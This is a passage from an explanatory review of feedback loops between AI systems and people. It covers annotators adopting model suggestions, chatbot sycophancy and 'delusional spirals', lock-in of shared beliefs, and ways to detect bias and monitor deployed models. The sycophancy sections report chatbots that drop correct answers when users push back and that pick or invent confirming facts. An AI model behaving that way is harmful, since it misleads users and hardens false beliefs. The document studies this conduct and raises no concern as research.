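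Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further, arguing that the feedback loop already operates in hiring, where people copy a model's preferences and the resulting decisions enter the data for the next model. They cite the résumé experiment as evidence that people copy the model, but that experiment did not track whether any of the decisions entered a training set.

Annotation provides more direct evidence, because annotators' answers are often used as training data. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from recorded community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. In the main experiment, the quotations came from discussions about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. People chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they couldn't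 see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase.

The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. Without them, annotators found only four quotations in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. When annotators had the suggestions, they found 19, which tied it for second most common. These changes are not necessarily errors, because the labels required interpretation and unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another. But the assisted labels no longer provided an independent human view, and the suggestions did not save time.

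These annotators accepted at least two-thirds of the suggestions that an unassisted group would have rejected. If people absorbed 70% of a model's excess skew, the 10-point limit in Taori and Hashimoto's example would rise to about 33 points. This figure is a calculation, because Schroeder and colleagues did not retrain a model on the assisted labels. It does not assume that people stay biased after they stop using the AI, because the suggestions affect the labels as people write them.

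Mixing people with AI can also preserve variety that AI systems lose on their own. Hashemi and colleagues describe two 2026 experiments with networks of people and language models. In Shiiku and colleagues' experiment, participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. In Gaubert and colleagues' experiment, opinions spread through a network, and preliminary evidence suggested that mixed groups ended up less polarised.

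## What happens when the model also adapts to its users?

In most experiments on people who pick up an AI's bias, the AI was fixed and treated everyone alike. But a chatbot's answers depend on what its user has said, and developers retrain chatbots using people's ratings and messages. Users and chatbots can therefore influence each other, both within a single conversation and across a population of users.

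The best-known form of this adaptation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of medical and mathematical queries. In 15% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. Training on people's ratings is a likely cause. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet people rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training the next model on such ratings will tend to make it more sycophantic.

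### How agreement misleads a rational user

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. When a user suggests an idea, the chatbot offers examples that fit the idea instead of ones typical of the world. Each example may be true, just as every ballot returned to the *Literary Digest* was genuine, but together they are unrepresentative.

Let p(*h* | *d*₀) be the probability a user gives to a hypothesis *h* after some first observation *d*₀. The user tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, and receives an example, *d*₁. A rational user then applies Bayes' rule:

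p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀)

An impartial chatbot draws its examples from the real world. Each example *d* adds log p(*d* | *h*) to the score of hypothesis *h*, so after many examples the hypothesis that best predicts the world has the highest score. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws from p(*d* | *h*\*), the distribution of examples expected if the user's hypothesis *h*\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as if the chatbot were impartial.

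Suppose users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so someone who is 70% sure of an idea has a 70% chance of proposing it. The overall chance of receiving a particular example is then the sum of p(*d*₁ | *h*\*) × p(*h*\* | *d*₀) over all hypotheses. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when we average over every example the user might see:

average of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = p(*h* | *d*₀)

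On average, the user learns nothing from the conversation. For example, suppose a user is 70% sure that a supplement improves sleep. If it works, 80% of people who try it report sleeping better, and if it doesn't, 40% do. The sycophantic chatbot gives a positive report as often as the user expects one, which is 68% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4). A positive report makes the user 82% sure, and a negative one makes the user 44% sure. The user's average confidence therefore stays at 70%, whether or not the supplement works. If it doesn't work, an impartial chatbot's first report would lower that average to 59%.

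Each user's belief, though, moves away from 70% as the conversation continues, and the user becomes more and more certain of one answer. About 70% of users end up sure that the supplement works and 30% sure that it doesn't, regardless of the truth. The patrols in the urn model behaved similarly when crime rates were equal. The users in this derivation don't want to be proved right, and their only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are independent of what they told it.

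### A rule-guessing experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. They guessed, rated their confidence, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, repeating this until they had made three guesses. Many people's first guess is too narrow, such as "numbers increasing by two". Every sequence was meant to obey the true rule, but the chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

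| Sequences from the chatbot | Example after the guess "increases by two" | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | Its own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and both groups grew more confident. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find it. Most of them still failed, but they appropriately became much less confident.

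The theory most directly concerns the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences, but that difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. Contradicting a guess may not help much if similar guesses remain possible. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increases in equal steps", whereas a random sequence can rule out several narrow rules at once.

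Dropout may also have inflated the success rate in the random condition, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences. The participants who dropped out probably would not have succeeded. If we count them all as failures, the success rate falls to about 25%, which is still far above the rate with the default chatbot.

A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the default chatbot. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the flattery. It is unclear why the default chatbot chose the examples it did. It may have been trying to please users, or it may have treated a guess as a request for a matching example. The task lasted about five minutes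 and nobody had a stake in the answer, so the size of the effect on political or personal beliefs is unknown.

### Delusional spirals

Some users have become convinced during long chatbot conversations that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a support organisation, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases. The cases alone cannot show what caused them, so the paper examines whether sycophancy could in principle produce such beliefs in someone who reasons perfectly.

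In their model, a user starts undecided between a true and a false statement, for instance that vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability they currently give it.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and makes whatever report best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
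4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of *π*. They call it a catastrophic spiral when a user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

When a user trusts the chatbot, each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood after seeing 12 more reports for it than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, half of the users spiral, because each becomes certain of whichever side they leaned towards early on. In simulations, significantly more users spiralled than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

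A chatbot can cause spirals without inventing facts. Chandra and colleagues simulated a factual chatbot, which can choose which of two facts to report but must report it truthfully. It caused fewer spirals than a chatbot that could invent facts, but more than an impartial one. Only 40% of facts support the falsehood, but when a user states it, at least one of the chatbot's two facts will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot could find a supporting one 99% of the time. A ban on false statements therefore constrains a chatbot very little when many facts support each side.

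By the same figures, a user who is almost certain of the falsehood is stuck, hearing mostly support for it, if *π* is above 17% with a chatbot that makes things up, or above 42% with a factual one. Chandra and colleagues use 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of *π* for leading models. Below these thresholds, a user who passes 99% certainty will probably recover if the conversation goes on long enough, but the simulations still count that user as having spiraled.

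Warning users also helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave some simulated users full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy, so they only had to work out how often it was sycophantic. These users spiralled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when *π* was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the risk fell, because users soon recognise a chatbot that nearly always agrees with them. When the researchers combined the two measures, the warned users were more vulnerable to the factual chatbot than to the one that made things up, probably because selective facts look more like ordinary evidence.

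These simulated users learn about the question only from the chatbot, which makes them unusually easy to mislead. If they also learned one fact from an independent source for each chatbot reply, then at the estimated rates of sycophancy, a chatbot that states only true facts could no longer keep a mistaken user mistaken. Outweighing a chatbot that invents facts would take at least two independent facts per reply. This may be why the most serious reported cases often involve people who spend long hours with a chatbot and withdraw from friends and family, though the delusion could also cause the withdrawal.

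### A model's own earlier verdicts

A model's judgements can also drift during a conversation when the user expresses no opinion. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a meal was healthy. The models answered each question either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

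Earlier verdicts changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of the comparisons, though some of these changes were due to chance, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. The average shift was about 5 percentage points. It was roughly 4 points on questions a model had always answered the same way in a fresh conversation, and 13.5 points on those where it had been most uncertain. The effect was therefore largest in borderline cases, where an independent judgement is most valuable.

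Overall, 50 earlier questions had no more effect than five, so the drift did not build up as a delusional spiral does. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so most of the shift may come even sooner. But one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, became steadily more likely to say "yes" between five questions and 50.

Temkit provides good evidence that a model's earlier judgements disturb later ones, but poor evidence that the model reinforces its own verdicts. The paper concludes that past verdicts pull new ones in the same direction, with an additional drift towards "no". In the code reviews, however, two of the models had about an 87% chance of saying "no" in a fresh conversation, so that figure could rise by only about 13 points. The reported shift after a series of mostly "no" answers was between 32 and 39 points, and by the paper's formula it was towards "yes".

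The disturbance seems to come mainly from the judgements, not just from the length of the conversation. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly mixed judgements with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the shift in code reviews fell from 30 points to 5 in one model and from 45 to 18 in the other.

### When a whole population shares one model

A chatbot that learns from all its users can pass one person's opinion on to the others, and eventually back to the person it came from. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this can lead to lock-in, where a population holds a belief so firmly that contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

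Their model has one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps taking independent measurements, which are noisy but correct on average. The users never talk to one another, but at each step they see the AI's current estimate, and the AI sees theirs. Each party weights an estimate by how much evidence seems to lie behind it, which we can call its confidence. (Formally this is the precision, or 1 divided by the variance, so ten measurements count for ten times as much as one.) The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by *λ*₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by *λ*₂. A value of 1 means trusting the other party's evidence as much as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. At each step:

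user's confidence = own measurements + *λ*₂ × AI's previous confidence

AI's confidence = own measurements + (*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × each user's previous confidence

Each user treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains the user's own earlier opinion. The user therefore counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from the inflated result, and everyone counts it again. Substituting the first equation into the second shows what happens to confidence that goes from the AI to the users and back:

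AI's confidence = measurements + (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ × AI's confidence two steps earlier

If (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is less than 1, the echo fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence grows exponentially, while each person adds only one real measurement per step. New measurements soon have almost no weight, and the errors in the earliest ones become permanent. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when trust is above about 0.1 in each direction. At 0.2, the product is about 4, so ten round trips multiply the old confidence by about a million.

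Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the population has zero probability of settling on exactly the true value, but the error can still be small. With 100 users and trust of 0.2, the equations above imply a typical final error of less than a tenth of the error in one person's single measurement, because the early estimates pool many people's evidence. The greater danger is false certainty, because the population could no longer respond to better evidence if the early measurements shared a bias or the true value later changed.

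The threshold also depends on how the AI combines opinions. Adding up the confidence of 100 users makes the AI extremely confident. If it averaged their confidence instead, *λ*₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would reduce to *λ*₂ > 1, so lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI's evidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. The risk of lock-in from a chatbot with millions of users therefore depends on whether it presents a common opinion as if millions of people had reached it independently.

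Giving each user a personal model would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, as Qiu and colleagues point out, so it would not necessarily prevent the problem. In their equations, a single user and an AI lock in only if *λ*₁*λ*₂ is above 1, which requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. But the AI in those equations reports its estimate honestly, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a single user at ordinary levels of trust.

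Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions on a topic from the discussion forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that saw the group's opinions and advised each person. For all four topics tested, the opinions converged to near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

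The instructions made this outcome likely by describing the authority as an expert, telling it to choose one of the existing opinions, and telling the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance. No new evidence arrived during the simulation. The simulation therefore shows that a loop can make opinions converge under these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how often real users would behave this way.

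### Evidence from a million conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of conversations on a website that offered access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After cleaning, it contained 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

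To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the tree has *T* concepts and this branch has *B*, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

The score is 1 if the concepts in every pair are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If the concepts in each pair shared a branch containing a thousandth of the tree, the score would be about 0.55.

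The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts together fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the increases may reflect people discovering more uses for the chatbot. Users also chose which model to use, so moving certain tasks from one to the other could change both trends without changing anyone's ideas.

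The researchers therefore used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope at a particular moment, on the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The method assumes that other influences, such as the news or the mix of users, change smoothly. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches. But for the last GPT-3.5 version, only two of six measures showed a significant downturn, and one changed in the opposite direction. An analysis that followed the most active users over time found a negative effect on all six measures, but only two of these effects were significant.

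Even a clear downturn on these dates would not show that the feedback loop caused it. A new version has learned from more recent human data, but it may also differ in ability, style, answer length and how readily it discusses sensitive subjects, and any of these could change what people ask. It may also attract new users as soon as it is released. An AI model can also influence a population without a feedback loop. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a model of a social network in which a fixed AI rewrites the messages people send, and the AI's bias affects the opinion the network settles on.

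A fairer test would randomly assign users to two versions of the model, identical except that one had learned from recent conversations. Only a company with its own chatbot could easily do this. The test would also need to measure users' beliefs, because people can ask about a narrower range of subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why diversity dropped.

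### Groups of people and AI

The experiments on mixed groups of people and language models did not retrain the models, so they show how models respond to people's contributions during a task, not what happens over generations of training.

Adding AI to a human group increased the variety of its stories in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025). Participants in a 5 × 5 grid chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it, for 25 rounds, starting from a story about a man called John who had lost his key. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but became less so, as GPT-4o kept returning to cosmic themes. The mixed network's stories became more varied and ended up the most diverse. The human-only network had the lowest average diversity, because people tended to keep John and his key.

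*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of people, AI models or both in a game where players guessed a hidden word. After each guess, players learned how close its meaning was to the hidden word, and they passed their best guess to the next player. The share of guesses that were unique was 37% in AI-only groups, 58% in mixed groups and higher in human groups, but the mixed groups scored best on average. The AI players nearly always tried words close to the best guess so far, which works well near the answer but not far from it. People were more willing to try unrelated words when the best guess so far was poor, and the AI could then build on what they found. Groups that mixed two different AI models did better than either model alone, but not as well as groups of people and AI. A moderate loss of variety can therefore accompany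 better results, as long as the group still explores enough.

People may also be able to make corrections that groups of models often can't, as Hashemi and colleagues found when they compared the two in the song experiments.

The evidence on polarisation is much weaker. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a similar grid. They coded each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation by the variance. After eight rounds, the variance was 0.20 in the mixed network, 0.45 in the human-only network and 0.36 on average in the AI-only networks.

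The mixed and human-only networks each ran only once. The 21 AI-only runs varied by much more than the differences between these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 (calculated from the published margin of error), so a single result of 0.20 could easily be due to chance. Participants also had to choose the statement their group would most likely agree with, which encourages consensus whoever takes part. When the AI agents gave their own opinions instead, polarisation ended at 0.57.

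Lower polarisation is not always good either. In the mixed network, it fell because the statements denying a link between red meat and disease disappeared. Qiu and colleagues would count this as a loss of diversity and a possible sign of lock-in. Whether it is an improvement depends on which side was right, which a measure of agreement cannot show.

How people use the AI also affects how varied their ideas are as a group. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with AI help at different stages. The group's range of ideas narrowed when the AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied them and the AI only polished the wording.

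## How can unrepresentative data and growing bias be detected?

Maghool and Ceravolo describe bias as a deviation from a chosen reference, so detecting it requires a comparison. Detecting that a group's ideas have narrowed also requires comparing them with how varied they were before. The easiest comparisons don't need data on outcomes, so a team can make them before it starts using a model. Others need records of what happened to people, and detecting a feedback loop requires information that the model has not influenced.

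### The make-up of the data

A team can begin by comparing each group's share of the training data with its share in a census or another reference. If people over 75 make up 8% of the population but only 2% of 5,000 records, chance is not a plausible explanation for the 6-point gap, because a random sample of that size would typically be off by 0.4 percentage points.

The reference data used to check a training set has to describe the target population. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at American hospitals for military veterans. Women had 7.6% of the operations in 2013, which was the correct share for those hospitals, although it would look like a serious shortage compared with a census. By 2023 their share had risen to 11.5%, so a training set from 2013 no longer matched even the hospitals it came from.

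This check covers only characteristics that both sources record. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey matched the population on education and race, but its estimate was still 14 percentage points too high. A mismatch can also be harmless, as it was for the red digits in the retraining experiments.

### Telling training cases from new ones

A classifier can compare all the recorded features at once. The team mixes equal numbers of training cases and recent cases, labels each by its source, and trains the classifier to predict the source. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) calls this the classifier two-sample test. If the two sets are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-out cases, its accuracy would rarely exceed 53% by chance, so 60% would be clear evidence of a difference.

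An accuracy near 50% means only that this classifier found no difference in these features. In the invented clinic, half of each group tested positive. The test results therefore looked the same in the clinic, where 90% of patients came from group A, and in the hospital, where 50% did. A classifier that saw only test results could do no better than guess, even though the disease model was much less accurate at the hospital.

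High accuracy in the classifier test does not prove harm either. A new scanner might make every image it produces easy to recognise as recent without affecting any diagnosis. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing shift detectors on 14 datasets. The classifier test was not among them, but these detectors also worked without the outcomes of the new cases. In one dataset of personal incomes, the model's accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the new cases, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time. When the link between features and outcomes stays the same, a shift lowers the model's accuracy only if it brings in more of the cases that the model gets wrong.

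Nguyen and colleagues' own detector measures how easily a model can learn to contradict its predictions on new cases while staying right on known ones. With one of the two models they tried, the detector caught at least 99% of the test batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, but it raised false alarms every time on two of the seven harmless ones. They counted a shift as harmless if overall accuracy fell by less than 4.8 points. A shift could therefore count as harmless even if accuracy fell by 30 points for a group that makes up 10% of cases, because that would lower overall accuracy by only three points.

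### Errors by subgroup

Once outcomes are available, the team can measure accuracy and calibration separately for each subgroup. Suppose a model is right for 55 of 100 people in one group. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 65%. This sample is enough to show that the model does worse for this group than for one where it is right 85% of the time, but not that it does better than tossing a coin. Halving the standard error to 2.5 points would take 400 people. In the British police test, a sample of 60 Black women was enough to reveal a problem because the gap was large.

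Checking calibration requires even more data, because it compares predictions with outcomes at each level of risk. If the team divides 100 people into ten equal risk bands, each band has ten people. In a band where the true risk of illness is 50%, the observed rate will typically differ from the true rate by 16 percentage points.

Problems may also affect only people with a combination of characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic group. Dividing 10,000 test records by two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and two types of scanner produces 120 subgroups with an average of 83 people. If one ethnic group makes up 2% of the records, its 20 subgroups will average ten people. About six of the 120 95% confidence intervals will miss the true figure by chance, so the worst subgroup result may also be due to chance. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, picks out subgroups using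 both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it. For groups of 50 or fewer, it replaces a standard method of calculating confidence intervals that works very poorly in small samples.

When teams evaluate a model by group, they often drop the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper fits a regression to all the groups together, so results for women and for older people, for instance, can help estimate the model's accuracy for older women. It reports reliable estimates even for some groups of fewer than 25 people. But such a regression may hide a fault that affects only a combined group, such as older women.

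Even a very large dataset can contain too few cases to compare groups reliably. In a test set of about 34,000 operations, Davis and colleagues compared the share of deaths that a model had flagged in advance among women and men. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 22.5 points lower for women to 21.5 points higher, because very few women had died. The full dataset included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaskan Native patients after 2013, or about 290 operations and perhaps three deaths a quarter, and the researchers limited their racial comparisons to Black and White patients.

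### When nobody recorded the group

Many teams cannot make these comparisons because the records do not include the relevant groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group.

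Bissoto and colleagues trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then used a clustering method to automatically sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups of similar cases. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as sex, race and the angle of the X-ray.

Part of this difference arises because the clustering used the model's own predictions. The worst group consisted almost entirely of images the model had labelled as showing an enlarged heart, so its 61% accuracy mainly reflects how often such labels were right. Without that group, the lowest accuracy was 76%. The method still produced useful leads. Pacemakers were a defining feature of another weak group, and a check by race or sex alone would not have revealed this. However, the researchers could not fully explain what the images in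 several groups had in common.

A team can also guess people's groups from proxies such as names or addresses, but wrong guesses distort the comparison. Suppose a model is right for 85% of one group and 55% of another of equal size, and the proxy misclassifies a random fifth of each group. The measured accuracies will be 79% and 61%, so a gap of 30 points will look like 18. If the wrong guesses are not random, the measured gap can be too large or too small. For example, people whose names don't reveal their ethnicity may also differ in income or education, and the model may work better or worse for them than for the rest of their group.

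### Why a monitor can miss a feedback loop

A drift monitor checks whether a model's performance is getting worse after deployment. For example, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a model's running error with its error before deployment and raises an alarm if the increase is too large.

Monitoring only overall performance can miss a growing gap between groups. Davis and colleagues trained models on the 2013 operations to predict complications and followed them for ten years, recalibrating one copy of each whenever its overall calibration got worse. The pneumonia model needed four updates, which improved its predictions for both Black and White patients but did not close a gap in accuracy that had opened between the two groups. A gap can also shrink because predictions for one group get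 worse. Without updates, the difference in calibration between men and women narrowed because the predictions for men had deteriorated.

Feedback loops are harder to detect because a model's predictions can change the data used to check them. In the urn model with equal crime rates, if the software sends 62% of patrols to one area, about 62% of newly discovered crimes will also come from that area, so its forecasts look accurate. The lender whose interest rates caused defaults also ended up with perfectly calibrated predictions.

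The same can happen in medicine, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. The figures used here are invented for illustration and don't come from the paper. A hospital gives every patient radiotherapy, and a model learns that 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones are alive six months later. To spare people a treatment that seems futile, the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond best to radiotherapy, and without it only 20% of the patients survive six months. If the two groups are equally large, the model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so it appears to have improved even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing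 tumours have died.

A calibration check would catch this at first, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of those patients lived. But once the hospital refits the model to the new records, it will predict 20% and pass the check. A model can also fail the check because it helped, as when doctors save patients it predicted would die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove for a simple case that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment, it has not changed patients' outcomes, and so was not useful for those decisions.

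### References outside the loop

The choice of data therefore matters as much as the choice of performance measure. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) used simulations to compare six monitoring procedures, each pairing one of three criteria with either ordinary records or data from deliberate interventions. The procedures differ in the assumptions they require and in how quickly they detect a problem.

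Outcomes from randomly chosen cases are one source of independent information. If a lender approves a random 100 of the applicants it would normally refuse, and 25 default when the model had predicted 40, the difference is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence that the model overestimated their risk of default.

Randomly assigning the predictions themselves can show whether they change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving each case one of two predictions by chance and comparing the results. They estimate the number of cases needed for each prediction as

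*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

where *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* the difference between them. If 10% of borrowers default after a "low risk" label and 15% after a "high risk" label, the formula gives 336 borrowers per label. With that many, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and a detection rate of 80% would take roughly twice as many.

The test needs far larger samples to detect weak effects. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied it to data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly varied where items appeared on the page, treating the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test found an effect in the full data for men, but detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 cases. It can also miss effects that cancel out, such as when a label makes some people more likely to default and others less likely. It can detect a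 loop but not whether the loop makes bias worse. In medicine or lending, random predictions could also harm people.

A milder option is to give some people no prediction. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes setting aside such a group and using only its records to update a medical risk score. People who received a score and then went untreated can't serve as a substitute, because the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them. Members of the holdout group lose the benefit of the score, so the group should be no larger than necessary. The paper argues that this can still be the more ethical choice, because otherwise everyone's scores may become inaccurate.

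A frozen copy of an earlier model helps separate changes in the model from changes in the world. Davis and colleagues kept their 2013 models running unchanged beside the updated ones, so any change in the frozen models' performance had to come from the patients, their care or hospital record-keeping. But a frozen model is only partly independent of a feedback loop, because if the current model affects treatment, it also influences the outcomes used to test the frozen one.

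For language models, an archive of text written before AI-generated writing became common can serve a similar purpose. A fixed set of human-written biographies would have been a fairer test of the model retrained on its own biographies than each round's output. But an archive gradually goes out of date, and it cannot show how people would write today if they had never used AI.

The answers people give before seeing a model's suggestion can reveal a growing bias, as in the faces experiment. Long-term users' first answers may already be biased, so a team has to start collecting first answers early or compare them with the answers of people who have never used the model.

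### Can an observer spot a user's bias?

First answers show a bias only if someone knows the right answers. A chatbot that adapts to its user often has to infer what the user wants from their behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied whether an observer in this position could tell a biased user from an unbiased one. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and comes to favour the ones that seem best. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

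Suppose the user has a fixed bias, recognising only 75% of successes and mistaking 15% of failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time will seem to work 51% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15), and one that works 20% of the time will seem to work 27% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really worked 51% and 27% of the time would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only choices cannot do better than chance at telling the two users apart, however long the record. An observer who also sees the results can distinguish them.

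Confirmation bias works differently, because the user discounts failures more heavily the more they already believe in an option. An observer can expose it by making a favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will abandon the option, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. In simulations, this test correctly identified 95% of users after about 16 rounds if the observer made the user stay with the option, and after 27 if the user could switch.

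Biechy and colleagues conclude that telling preferences from biases requires intervention, but their proofs do not fully establish this. Whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias remains open, and forced failures cannot reveal a fixed bias in users who never mistake failure for success. The users were simulated, and their choices lack much of what a conversation contains, such as reasons and factual claims that a chatbot could check. The researchers acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users. They want a strict ban on fabricated results, and they recommend counter-evidence that the user can verify and low-stakes tests with the user's consent.

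### When human ratings shift

Teams often judge a model by people's ratings, but the raters' standards can change too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas from 0 to 10 twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they rated six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the program that selected the AI ideas to match the first ratings.

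The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the average score of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's own change on that idea, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

The 0.44-point increase is weak evidence that standards rose across the whole group, because it was not statistically significant (interval −0.12 to 1.01). There is much stronger evidence that individual ratings are unstable. A researcher's score for the same idea would have to change by more than about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed. The correction was also imprecise because each person rated only one idea twice, so the adjusted program may still have produced a small gain. Zhang and colleagues recommend including unchanged items in every round of ratings, and using several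 per person would make it easier to separate a shift in standards from noise.

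## What corrects a skewed sample, and what interrupts a feedback loop?

In the invented medical example, the clinic trained its model on 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, but a hospital that serves equal numbers of both groups wants to use it. The model predicts a 76% risk of disease after a positive blood test and 12% after a negative one, but the true risks for the hospital's patients are 60% and 20%.

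### Reweighting the clinic's records

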